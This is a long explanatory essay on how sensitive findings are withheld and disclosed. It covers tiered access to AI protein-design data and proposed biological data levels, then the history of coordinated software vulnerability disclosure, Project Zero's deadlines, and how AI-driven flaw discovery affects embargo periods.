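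Wittmann told Microsoft Research in an interview that all the major screening platforms had a patch within a week or two. But a patch that catches altered ricin might miss other altered toxins, so the team widened the test to 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and 10 from viruses. Before the patches, the tools differed widely, and some flagged hardly any of the versions most likely to have kept their function. Afterwards, the tools flagged many more. The team had worked in confidence for ten months, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. In about July 2024, the team informed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an association of more than 40 DNA suppliers and related organisations, and gave it the details of the fix.

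The team did not make any of the proteins, and a protein that a computer predicts will keep its shape may turn out to be harmless. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, a follow-up study, notes that the severity of the flaw remained unclear without laboratory tests. The team therefore had to decide how much to withhold without knowing how dangerous the information was.

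That decision took far longer than the repair. By Wittmann's account, the researchers wrote the first paper within a month, then spent 18 months to two years deciding what to include and how to release it. Some experts they consulted said nobody could build defences without the details, while others said such information should never be shared. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, one of the researchers, told a National Academies workshop that the field needed more formal norms for deciding what counts as a significant information hazard.

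The team posted a cautious version of the paper in December 2024 and restored a good deal of information before *Science* published it in October 2025 as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. For each item, the team asked whether releasing it would make an attack any easier than it already was, given that the AI tools were public. This test let them publish more than they had first expected. Biologists who design proteins told them that even the earlier version was more convincing than other warnings about AI and biosecurity, because it contained data.

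### How a researcher gets the withheld material

Reviewers for *Science* asked for some of the details that the authors had left out. The authors offered to share them through a permanent system open only to vetted researchers, and the journal accepted. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for handling an information hazard.

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, holds the material. Tessa Alexanian, its technical lead, told Microsoft Research that the researchers had sorted it into three tiers. The first contains the altered protein sequences, which would save an attacker from having to generate them. The second also shows which sequences the screening tools missed. The third contains the code for the whole process.

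Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, using checks modelled on those that DNA suppliers apply to their customers. Alexanian said that the designers had thought mainly about what should rule a person out. Someone at a recognisable institution with a reason for asking should have little trouble, and so should someone with a good explanation for currently having no institution. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons and invites them to reply. Approved applicants receive the material after signing an agreement written for the relevant tier, which includes a promise not to pass the material on.

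The material can be declassified when the risk has fallen, and another trusted organisation takes over if IBBIS can no longer run the scheme. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and staff in perpetuity, an idea it took from Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on AI.

This arrangement answers several of the complaints about the botulinum toxin, whose discoverers kept the sequence and decided who could see it. Scientists who want the Paraphrase data do not have to ask Microsoft. IBBIS is not completely neutral, though, because Alexanian co-wrote the paper. Microsoft's description of the declassification rule also gives neither a date nor a test for when the risk has fallen enough, so the material could stay restricted for a long time simply because nobody reviews the restriction.

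Microsoft's accounts date from the launch and give no figures for requests made or granted, so they cannot show whether the committee is quick or fair. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) draws on an interview with an unnamed small international organisation whose materials closely match those of the Paraphrase Project. Its expectations may therefore indicate what running the scheme involves. It expected to spend staff time on every applicant, and perhaps to need lawyers for the agreements and export controls.

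### Biosecurity Data Levels

IBBIS controls access to the output of a single study. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science* in February 2026, proposed controls for a whole class of data, on the grounds that AI models learn dangerous skills from their training data. Bloomfield and colleagues, some of whom also wrote the *Science* article, describe the scheme in detail. It has five Biosecurity Data Levels, named after laboratory safety levels, but the two scales do not correspond.

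| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Typical data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing of concern | The vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Genetic sequences and protein structures of these viruses | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals cross between species, survive outdoors or escape detection | Measurements of how viral proteins bind to animal and human tissue | Confirmed identity |
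| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and drugs | Laboratory tests of these traits; transmission rates for different variants | Approval of each use |
| 4 | How to make potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | Data on changes already shown to make such a virus more harmful or easier to spread | Screening in advance |

At levels 3 and 4, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, where they send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only results that pass a check can leave. The operator could also stop them from taking away a model trained on the most hazardous data. Health researchers already work this way. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) describes NIH's All of Us programme, which has more than 750,000 participants and lets researchers analyse its sensitive data on NIH's cloud platform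 without downloading them. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that such environments can handle large-scale AI training.

The evidence that data matter comes from models whose developers left viruses out of the training data. ESM3, a model that designs proteins, did noticeably worse on virus-related tests after its developers removed viral proteins. Evo 2, which works with whole genomes, was trained without the viruses that infect complex organisms and did poorly at predicting how mutations affect human viruses. Researchers who helped write the proposal then gave Evo 2 extra training on viruses that infect people. It got better at predictions for human viruses not included in that training, and at predicting which variants of the covid-19 virus escape immunity.

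The last experiment also shows why leaving data out is a weak safeguard: if the data are public, anyone with the skill can put them back into an open model. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, the *Science* article's senior author, made this point in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). She said developers currently have no expert guidance on which data are dangerous, so some guess.

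The proposal covers only new data, because nobody can withdraw data already online. US rules on the most dangerous pathogens control who may possess the organisms but not who may read their sequences, and Judd notes that many of these sequences are still in GenBank, a public database run by NIH. Level 1 controls would therefore protect little, since developers can already download many viral sequences. The controls could do more at the higher levels, where the data come from slow and expensive experiments, most of which have not been done yet.

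That argument depends on models needing such experiments. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model cannot easily predict from a genome alone how a virus will behave in a body. But they note that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and say they would have to revise the levels if this approach generally works well. They present their lists of data types as hypotheses to test.

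They want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting them, and a committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. A scientist who disagreed could appeal to an independent body. These provisions address the complaints about NIH's genetic data committees. The rules would bind everyone, including companies that take no federal money, which the July 2026 policy on dangerous research does not cover.

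### Controlling the tools instead

Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Published in January 2026, a month before the *Science* article, it covers AI models that make predictions or designs in biology. How strictly a developer should check a user depends on how dangerous the tool is and how much of it the user gets. A user who has the full model can remove its safeguards and pass it on. If the user only has access through an application programming interface (API), the model stays on the developer's computers, and the developer can watch for suspicious patterns in the requests and refuse to answer.

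| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will bind to other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Covers proteins or genomes from many forms of life, without laboratory validation | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Redesigns a virus used in gene therapy to evade immunity | Those who also have a reason to use it | Identified, legitimate users |
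| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens and validated with new experiments | Those with a specific project that needs it | Those who also have a reason to use it |

In the lightest check, a developer confirms a researcher's email address and affiliation. To establish that the researcher has a reason for access, the developer might hold a video call or inspect identity papers, and check that the person has published or belongs to a relevant company. To verify a specific project, the developer needs grant documents or confirmation from a colleague who knows the plans. Even these checks are less strict than those DNA suppliers apply to customers who order dangerous sequences, because a design on a computer still has to be physically made.

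NTI's framework and the data levels depend on each other. If a model's code and training data are both public, anyone with enough computing power can rebuild it, however carefully the developer guards the finished version. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees described biological AI tools as a condensed form of their training data. The proposals differ most in how they would be enforced. NTI relies on developers, funders and hosting platforms to adopt its framework, while the data levels would ideally become law.

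Academic developers have little reason to restrict access to their work voluntarily. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), an essay by a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees, says it took years to persuade such committees to give credit for open software. Most committees would not see a restricted release as an achievement, and the developer would also have to pay to keep the service running.

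### Would these controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by the same academic, applies the data levels to a hard case. Scientists openly shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories were studying how its spike protein attaches to human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech were choosing vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that early research linked mutations to infection and immunity, so it would probably have fallen into level 3 or 4.

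To address this, the proposal would lift the restrictions during a significant outbreak. The essay objects that in January 2020 nobody knew how significant the outbreak would be. A panel of experts would have had to decide quickly, perhaps before it had met, at a time when the case for caution about a new virus also looked strong.

How long the controls would have delayed researchers depends on the level. The genome itself belongs in level 1, where access could be as simple as it is at GISAID, a database of virus genomes where users register with an institutional email address and accept the terms. Case-by-case approval is slower. Scientists who want to use restricted terms or sequences with Biohub's biological AI tools must fill out a *Request for Research Access*, and Biohub warns that a review may take up to 30 days. Only about two months passed between the release of the genome and the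 declaration of a pandemic, so one such review could have taken half that time.

An exception for the virus causing an outbreak might not be enough. Scientists facing a new virus start from what they know about its relatives, and rules adopted years earlier would restrict some of that knowledge too. The exception would have to cover related viruses and take effect without a committee's approval, for instance when a health agency reports a cluster of unexplained cases. Another remedy is to vet researchers beforehand. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, is designing an AI system for pandemic response and wants to define clear criteria for access in advance, so that responsible users anywhere in the world can get the data they need.

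### Who is left out, and who pays

Legitimacy checks favour people at rich, well-known institutions. Several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees worried about scientists at newer or poorer organisations, particularly in the Global South, and one wanted a person to read each application so that an automatic test would not reject unusual cases. Others said that foreign scientists might distrust and avoid a platform run by the US government, and that some researchers might not want to reveal their interests for fear of losing funding or being intimidated.

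An API can also widen access to a model. Someone without powerful computers or programming skills gets little from a model's raw files, but can use a hosted version through a web page. A hosted tool with light checks may therefore reach more people than an open one, although it is less useful to a specialist who wants to inspect or change the model.

Controlled access requires money for reviewers, computers and lawyers. IBBIS has its endowment. UK Biobank's *Tiered access* describes three tiers of data that cost researchers different amounts. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a secure platform, with user fees covering some of the running costs. Without steady funding, routine problems can slow a scheme down. In June 2026, PhysioNet's *Delays in reviewing applications for credentialed access* (2026) warned applicants for medical data of significant delays because of staffing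 changes in the research group that runs PhysioNet.

### When a copy leaks

UK Biobank holds genetic, medical and imaging data from 500,000 volunteers, and researchers have used it in more than 18,000 papers. In April 2026 an anonymous researcher reported by email that its data was for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. UK Biobank (2026) found three listings. The data did not include names or addresses, and the charity believes nobody bought it. Alibaba, which owns Xianyu, removed the listings with the support of the British and Chinese governments.

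UK Biobank had approved every project involved. At one hospital, a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's login, and at another, a temporary employee had used a registered researcher's account. The vetting had worked as designed, but it did not include a way to confirm who was using each account.

UK Biobank had required most researchers to work on its own platform since mid-2024, where the rules and some technical controls barred them from downloading individual records. But they could download their results, and nobody checked those files for individual records. After the leak, UK Biobank closed the platform and said it would stay closed until staff could inspect what researchers took out. An automated system for these checks is due in early 2027. UK Biobank also banned the investigators and institutions involved, which presumably shut out some researchers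 who had done nothing wrong.

Older copies of the data are harder to deal with. From 2012, approved researchers downloaded UK Biobank data to their own computers and promised to delete it when they finished. UK Biobank now plans to ask them to confirm the deletion and to audit some of their answers, as its contracts allow. The Paraphrase scheme also gives material to approved users and relies on a signed promise, though far fewer people are likely to request the material.

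Bloomfield and colleagues propose several ways to catch a leak early or trace it. A provider could limit how much each user downloads, plant decoy records that no legitimate project would need, or hide a different mark in each user's copy so that an investigator who found a leaked file could tell whose copy it was. The marks do not yet reliably survive editing or laboratory use of the data, and an attacker might be able to plant one to frame someone else.

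## How did software security come to report flaws first and publish later?

Microsoft's team warned DNA suppliers about the flaw in their screening tools before publishing anything. Software security researchers had long reported flaws before publishing them, but they settled on this practice only after years of arguing with the companies whose products they tested.

A vendor can usually patch a software flaw, so the flaw has to stay secret only until customers have installed the patch. The dispute was about vendors who felt little urgency to write patches.

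### Secrecy without an end date

In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. The US Defense Department's research agency responded by founding the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. The center has coordinated the disclosure of flaws ever since, according to CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. In its early years it checked each report, told the vendor and published nothing until there was a fix. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote in his newsletter, Crypto-Gram (2001), that vendors therefore had no reason to hurry and many flaws went unfixed for years.

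Frustrated researchers turned to full disclosure. On Bugtraq, a mailing list that began in 1993, they posted the details of flaws, often with an exploit (code that uses the flaw to attack a system). The posts let network administrators check immediately whether their systems were at risk, but also helped attackers choose targets.

Schneier (2000), in *Crypto-Gram*, described a "window of exposure", a curve showing how many people can exploit a flaw over time. The curve rises when someone announces the flaw, rises steeply when someone releases an automatic attack tool, and falls as users install the patch. The total danger is the area under the curve. Secrecy is meant to keep the curve low, while full disclosure is meant to shorten it by making the vendor patch sooner. Schneier conceded that full disclosure does damage, in some cases more than it does good, but he thought nobody could enforce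 the alternative: "Information naturally disseminates, and strategies that go against that are doomed." He wanted networks to rely instead on constant monitoring, a service his company sold.

Microsoft made the vendors' case a year later, after worms such as Code Red and Nimda had caused billions of dollars of damage. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001), Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the publication of step-by-step attack instructions "information anarchy". He pointed out that all the recent worms had used published techniques, and that some had copied the exploit code down to the file names. He thought administrators didn't need to know how a flaw worked to protect against it, just as a person doesn't need to know how to cause a headache to take an aspirin. "It's simply indefensible for the security community to continue arming cybercriminals,"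 he wrote. The Register's *MS 'Security Framework' is another .NET vulnerability* (2001) reported that large companies and security vendors liked the essay and that it was "panned by nearly everyone else". Schneier replied that Microsoft was leading a campaign to "restrict the free flow" of information about flaws.

Culp's evidence supported withholding exploit code much better than it supported secrecy in general. By his own account, vendors had released patches for these flaws before the worms appeared, in some cases a year before. The worms spread because users had not installed the patches. Ready-made code made attacks on those users much easier, but a warning that the flaw existed would have helped a novice attacker far less.

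### The 45-day rule

CERT/CC had already adopted a compromise like this. In October 2000, Hernan (2000) told Bugtraq readers in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* that the center would now publish flaws 45 days after receiving a report, whether or not the vendor had a patch. It could move the date if, for example, attackers were already using the flaw or the fix required a change to an industry standard. Government Technology reported that the center would still not publish exploits.

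CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains that large companies already find a 45-day deadline hard to meet, so a shorter one would not help much. It adds that researchers who see no prospect of responsible publication often feel they have to publish the flaw themselves to force the vendor to act. The deadline therefore gave researchers a reason to wait before publishing and gave vendors an end date they did not control.

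For some years people called this arrangement "responsible disclosure", which implied that anyone who published sooner was irresponsible. In 2010 Microsoft replaced the term with "coordinated vulnerability disclosure", which is now the usual name.

### From report to publication

Suppose a researcher discovers that a malformed picture lets an attacker take over any phone with a certain messaging app. In a case that goes well:

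1. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the vendor, with enough detail for its engineers to reproduce it.
2. The vendor confirms the flaw and works out which versions have it and how serious it is.
3. The two sides agree on an embargo. The clock usually starts on the day of the report, so the vendor gains nothing by answering slowly.
4. The vendor writes a fix, tests it on every version it supports, and looks for the same mistake elsewhere in its code.
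5. The vendor gives the flaw a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, a public catalogue that began in 1999. The number lets everyone know that they are discussing the same flaw. The vendor can reserve it during the embargo without revealing any details.
6. The vendor releases the patch with an advisory, which names the affected products, tells users what to do and credits the researcher.
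7. The researcher publishes the technical details, either on the same day or after users have had time to install the patch. Other specialists can then check that the fix works and search for similar flaws in other products.

The process most often fails at the second step. If a vendor does not respond, acts in bad faith or denies that the flaw exists, CERT/CC treats that as a reason to publish early.

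Two international standards cover the vendor's role in disclosure. ISO/IEC 29147 describes how a vendor receives reports and issues advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 describes how it investigates and repairs the flaw between those two steps. Neither standard sets a deadline, so the researcher, the coordinator and the vendor have to decide on one.

### When many vendors share a flaw

A flaw shared by several vendors' products is harder to handle, because one vendor's patch can reveal it in the others. In November 2026, CERT/CC published *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)*, about a mistake common to several archive tools and other programs on Apple computers. Apple's file system can treat "ß" and "ss" as the same letters in a file name, but the programs treated them as different. An attacker could get past a program's checks and overwrite a protected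 file by spelling its name the other way. Several vendors had to issue their own patches.

In such cases somebody has to find all the vendors, pass the report on and get them to agree on a date. CERT/CC does this when a reporter asks and it accepts the case. It also helps test patches and notify companies that build the faulty code into their own products. If it is unclear which vendor should assign the CVE number, the center assigns one itself to avoid delay. A third ISO document, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5895, gives guidance on cases with several parties.

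CERT/CC may share the details of a flaw early with anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, often including vendors whose products turn out not to have the flaw. It may also warn its sponsors and the operators of critical infrastructure. Each recipient may help with the repair, but may also leak the details. Early warnings protect some organisations before others.

Even with a coordinator, vendors rarely finish their patches at the same time. Lin, Hassan and Adams studied flaws that affected products from several companies authorized to issue CVE numbers. The median gap between the first and last patch ranged from 35 days to more than a year. If all the vendors publish when the first patch is ready, customers of the slower vendors remain exposed, but waiting for the last patch keeps other customers from installing patches that are already finished.

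Coordination also takes a lot of correspondence. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (Sridhar, Householder and colleagues, 2021) analysed data on 434,000 emails that had passed through CERT/CC since 1993. The center later added a web platform called VINCE. On 17 September 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which had paid for VINCE, launched a replacement that it runs itself, according to *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (French, 2026). The main American system for discussing flaws before they become public has thus moved from a university to a government agency.

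### Project Zero's deadlines

Google founded Project Zero in 2014 to look for serious flaws in widely used software, including its competitors' products. It gave vendors 90 days, twice as long as CERT/CC did, but was much less willing to negotiate. The team has since changed its rules several times.

| From | When Project Zero publishes the technical details |
|---|---|
| 2014 | When the vendor releases a fix, or after 90 days if there is none |
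| January 2020 | After 90 days, even if the fix came earlier |
| April 2021 | 30 days after a fix that met the 90-day deadline; immediately if the vendor missed the deadline |
| November 2026 | After 90 days, fixed or not |
| February 2027 | After 60 days, fixed or not |
| January 2028 | After 30 days, fixed or not |

For the first five years, the team's main aim was to make vendors write patches faster (Willis, 2020). But a patch protects users only once they install it. Under the 2020 rule, a vendor that finished a patch on day 20 gave its customers 70 days to update before the team published the details. The team hoped this would encourage early patches, but Willis (2021) reported that patch times had not shifted significantly and that vendors still complained that details appeared before most users had updated.

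The 2021 rule therefore gave users 30 days to install a patch before the details came out. Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, if a vendor released a patch on day 47, the team published the details on day 77. Willis acknowledged that defenders would find it harder to test a patch or detect attacks without the details. He expected to shorten the periods soon, perhaps to 84 and 28 days in 2022, but the team kept them at 90 and 30 for more than five years.

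In July 2025 Project Zero also began announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire. Willis (2025) wanted to alert companies that build on other firms' components, since they often took a long time to pass a fix on to their customers. He called the notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", because it contained no technical details. It still creates a small attention hazard, since attackers can learn from it which product to examine.

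By late 2026, AI had made it easier for attackers to find flaws and to work out from a patch what it repaired. Silvanovich (2026) concluded in *Policy and Disclosure* that the 30 days allowed for installing patches no longer protected users. The new policy returns to the 2020 rule and shortens the deadline in stages. Reports had also become too numerous for the team to argue with vendors over whether each flaw was really fixed, so a fix no longer affects the publication date.

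Vendors told Project Zero that an immediate cut to its disclosure deadline would expose users while companies were still improving their processes. They also warned that a harsh deadline could make them fix Project Zero's reports ahead of more serious flaws reported by others, or lead some vendors to stop trying to meet the deadline. The team adopted a gradual schedule in response. It still allows rare exceptions, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in processor chips that took the industry many months to address.

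Silvanovich argues that the deadline should not depend on a flaw's severity, because severity does not affect how likely attackers are to find the flaw. By contrast, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives vendors 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027.

### Does publication make vendors patch faster?

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) provides the best-known statistical evidence. It combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq, and compared how quickly vendors patched flaws before and after the public knew of them. Disclosure made vendors nearly two and a half times as likely to release a missing patch at any given moment. For example, a vendor with a constant 1 per cent chance of finishing each day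 would take about 40 days on average instead of 100. Open-source vendors released patches faster than those that kept their code private.

Researchers do not choose at random which flaws to publish, so simply comparing patch times for public and private flaws can mislead. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed the study's data from 2001 to 2003 and found that public flaws had gone unpatched for longer than private ones. The blog's explanation was that researchers tended to report the worst flaws privately and vendors fixed those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, it concluded that private flaws took 35 per cent longer to patch than public ones, or 63 per cent longer in a later version.

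That conclusion does not match the blog's own numbers. Its model estimates how quickly patches arrive, so a positive effect of private reporting should mean faster patches, and the effect it calculates is positive. The blog also describes the model's fit as very poor, so the analysis gives little support to either side, though it shows how much the answer depends on the adjustments.

Arora and colleagues measured what happened after publication, whereas coordinated disclosure relies on the threat of it. Project Zero's record is more direct evidence of how vendors respond to that threat. In 2022, Ryan Schoen of Project Zero reported that vendors had taken an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. But there was no comparison group without a deadline, and vendors may have fixed these flaws faster by neglecting others. The failed 2020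 experiment suggests that vendors respond more to a fixed date than to a reward for finishing early.

### Two papers in court

Some vendors have gone to court to block the publication of research. In 2008 researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands worked out the secret cipher in the MIFARE Classic, a chip card made by NXP. Companies had sold more than a billion of these cards, which people used to open office doors and pay fares on London's Oyster system and Dutch public transport. The cipher was weak enough for an attacker to copy a card. The researchers warned the Dutch government and NXP in March and planned to present the full paper at a conference in October.

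NXP asked a court in Arnhem to forbid publication, arguing that its customers needed much longer to replace their systems. The court refused in July. It gave great weight to freedom of expression and the public's interest in learning about the flaw, and reasoned that any damage would come from NXP's decision to sell a defective chip, not from the paper. The paper appeared in October as planned.

Two of its authors, Flavio Garcia and Roel Verdult, later examined the Megamos Crypto chip with Barış Ege. The chip is built into car keys to authenticate them, and the engine will not start without it. Volkswagen and several other manufacturers used it. The researchers reported the chip's weaknesses to its maker in November 2012, nine months before they were due to present their paper at the USENIX Security conference. Volkswagen learned of the work only later.

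This time, in June 2013, the High Court in London granted the vendors, Volkswagen and Thales (the company behind the cipher), a temporary injunction. The researchers had extracted the cipher from a program that a third party sold online to people who work with car keys. The judge, Colin Birss, thought that the program's makers had probably obtained the cipher improperly and that the researchers should have realised this. He recognised the value of academic speech but gave more weight to the security of millions of cars. The vendors had proposed a version of the paper without the cipher, but the researchers refused because other scientists could not have checked their results.

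The two courts weighed similar interests, but the information came from different sources. The Dutch team had studied the card and its signals directly, while the English case depended on a breach of confidence. How a team obtains a secret may therefore matter as much in court as what it intends to publish.

After two years of negotiation, the car paper appeared in August 2015 with one sentence missing. The program from which the researchers had taken the cipher had been on sale since 2009, and the injunction did not affect people who already had it. The delay may have kept some thieves from learning of the weakness, but many cars on the road still had the old chip, because carmakers cannot replace the chip in a key over the internet.

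### Legal protection for researchers

Even a researcher who reports privately may face legal trouble, because testing someone else's system without permission can break computer crime laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Many companies now offer a safe harbour, a written promise not to take legal action against people who follow the company's rules for testing and reporting. The promise does not bind prosecutors or other companies whose servers the researcher accesses during testing.

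Some governments have also added protections. A French law of October 2016 protects people who report flaws in good faith, but only if they report them to the national cybersecurity agency and no one else, according to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*. The law therefore offers little to researchers who also want to publish. In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the computer fraud law for good-faith security research, though companies can still sue.

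Governments are also making vendors set up a way to receive reports of flaws. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers of connected products must have a coordinated disclosure policy by December 2027. In July 2026, American, British, Dutch and Japanese bodies issued joint guidance on running vulnerability disclosure programmes (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*). The NSA, which once asked cryptographers for their manuscripts, helped develop the guidance.

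### Bug bounties and the price of silence

A bug bounty is a payment for reporting a flaw. Netscape offered one for its web browser in 1995, and Google, Facebook and Microsoft started programmes between 2010 and 2013. Platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd now run bounty programmes for other companies. These programmes give researchers money, a known contact and usually a promise of no legal action if they follow the rules. The vendor gets reports that might otherwise go to criminals or to brokers who sell flaws to governments.

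Many bug bounty programmes pay only if the researcher agrees to keep the flaw confidential, in some cases even after the vendor has fixed it. Critics object that this undermines coordinated disclosure, in which researchers agree to wait because they can publish later. A researcher who has agreed to confidentiality cannot set a deadline for publication, so the vendor has no more reason to hurry than it had in the 1990s.

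In March 2019 Jonathan Leitschuh told the video-call company Zoom that a malicious website could pull a Mac user into a call with the camera on. He turned down a bounty because its terms would have barred him from publishing even after a fix. Zoom only partly fixed the flaw within his 90-day deadline, and he published in July. Within days Zoom removed the hidden component responsible, and Apple released an update to delete it from users' Macs. If Leitschuh had accepted the bounty, Zoom would have faced much less pressure to finish the repair.

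Uber used its bounty programme to hide a data theft. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million of its customers and drivers and demanded payment. Uber paid them $100,000 through the programme and had them sign confidentiality agreements. The public learned of the theft a year later, and in 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation.

Companies have good reasons for some confidentiality, particularly when they invite outsiders to test a product before release. A contract could require confidentiality until a fixed date, after which the researcher may publish even if the vendor has not finished fixing the flaws.

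## When does a waiting period protect anyone?

Keeping a software flaw private for a while protects users only if few other people know of it or are about to find it, the vendor finishes a fix before the wait ends, and users install the fix. The fix also must not reveal the flaw to attackers while many people still run the old version.

In 2026, AI models that find flaws put all of these conditions in doubt.

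### How likely is a second finder?

Suppose other people find a flaw at random times, at an average rate of λ (lambda) finds a year, and the first finder waits t years before publishing. If we divide the wait into very short slices, each has the same tiny chance of a find. Multiplying the chances of no find in each slice gives exp(−λt), the chance that nobody else finds the flaw during the wait. The chance that somebody does is therefore 1 − exp(−λt).

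A well-known low estimate of λ comes from a 2017 RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart. They examined more than 200 flaws, with working exploits, that a private research group had collected between 2002 and 2016, and estimated that outsiders discover and publish about 5.7 per cent of such a collection within a year. That makes λ about 0.06 and the risk over a 90-day wait about 1.4 per cent. If outsiders rediscovered a flaw once a month on average, λ would be 12 and the risk over 90 days would be about 95 per cent.

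| Average rate of rediscovery | Risk in 7 days | Risk in 30 days | Risk in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% of flaws within a year (RAND) | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| 20% of flaws within a year (upper Harvard estimate) | 0.4% | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| One rediscovery a month | 21% | 63% | 95% |

The Harvard estimate, also from 2017, is by Trey Herr, Christopher Morris and Bruce Schneier, who had defended full disclosure in 2000. They examined records of more than 4,300 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, Android phones and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and found that 15 to 20 per cent had at least two independent finders within a year.

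RAND and the Harvard team counted different things. RAND studied flaws that professionals had chosen to keep and had built exploits for, and it counted a rediscovery only once that became public. The Harvard team used vendors' own records, which also include duplicate reports that never became public. Many people were searching the same products in the Harvard data, because those products were popular targets and companies paid outsiders to search some of them. Neither data set includes people who found a flaw and told nobody.

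The Harvard figures for Android also show a weakness in the simple model. About 20 per cent of those flaws had a second finder within 90 days. At a constant rate, that share would keep rising to about 60 per cent in a year, but it had risen only slightly by 120 days. This may be partly because vendors had fixed many of the flaws by then. Second finds may also cluster soon after the first, for instance when a new tool leads several researchers to the same code. If so, a yearly average would understate the risk in the first weeks, when the embargo is in force.

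These rates include honest researchers, who will probably report the flaw too. Nobody knows what share of finders mean harm, but if it is one in ten, a flaw that people find once a month on average is found by attackers 1.2 times a year. The risk that an attacker finds it within 90 days then falls to about 26 per cent.

### When a government keeps the flaw

An intelligence agency faces the same calculation when it finds a flaw it could use for spying. If it reports the flaw, the vendor can protect everyone, including the agency's targets, but if it keeps the flaw secret, its own country's computers stay exposed to anyone else who finds it.

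The United States decides such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. An agency that finds a flaw the public does not know about sends it to a secretariat at the NSA, with a recommendation to report it or keep it secret. Other agencies with a stake have five business days to agree or object. A review board from ten departments and agencies, including Homeland Security, Commerce and the CIA, decides disputed cases, by majority vote if necessary. Once a year, the board reconsiders each flaw it has kept secret.

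Its members have to weigh how useful the flaw is for intelligence, how many people use the product, and how likely adversaries are to find the flaw themselves. At RAND's rate, nobody else would have publicly reported about 94 per cent of the flaws by the first annual review, which favours keeping the useful ones. At the upper Harvard rate, someone else would have found one in five. If each flaw were rediscovered once a month on average, someone else would have found almost all of them long before the review, and a yearly check would be far too rare. Herr and colleagues estimated that up to a third of the previously unknown flaws attackers use each year might be rediscoveries of flaws the government was keeping, though this depended on a guess about how many the NSA held.

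A secret can be stolen as well as rediscovered. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published attack tools stolen from the NSA, and a month later the WannaCry worm used one of them to disable computers around the world. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many users had not installed it.

*Modernizing Global Vulnerability Standards For The Age Of AI* (2026), by the security company Rapid7, calls for updating the process now that AI finds flaws faster.

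### What AI did to each condition in 2026

In April 2026 Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported a critical flaw in an online shop. The vendor replied that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* relays his question of how many others had found the flaw and kept quiet, if ten honest researchers had found it. At that rate of about one report every four days, the chance that someone else will find the flaw during even a one-week wait is over 80 per cent. Anand picked a striking example, so the rate is probably not typical. But Anthropic also sees more rediscovery of the flaws its models find, though it gives no figure.

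Maintainers cannot write fixes as fast as reports arrive. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). As far as it knew, maintainers had patched 629 of them, about one in eight. That share should rise as maintainers work through recent reports. Some of the reports may be false alarms, since 3,225 went out without an independent check. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year.

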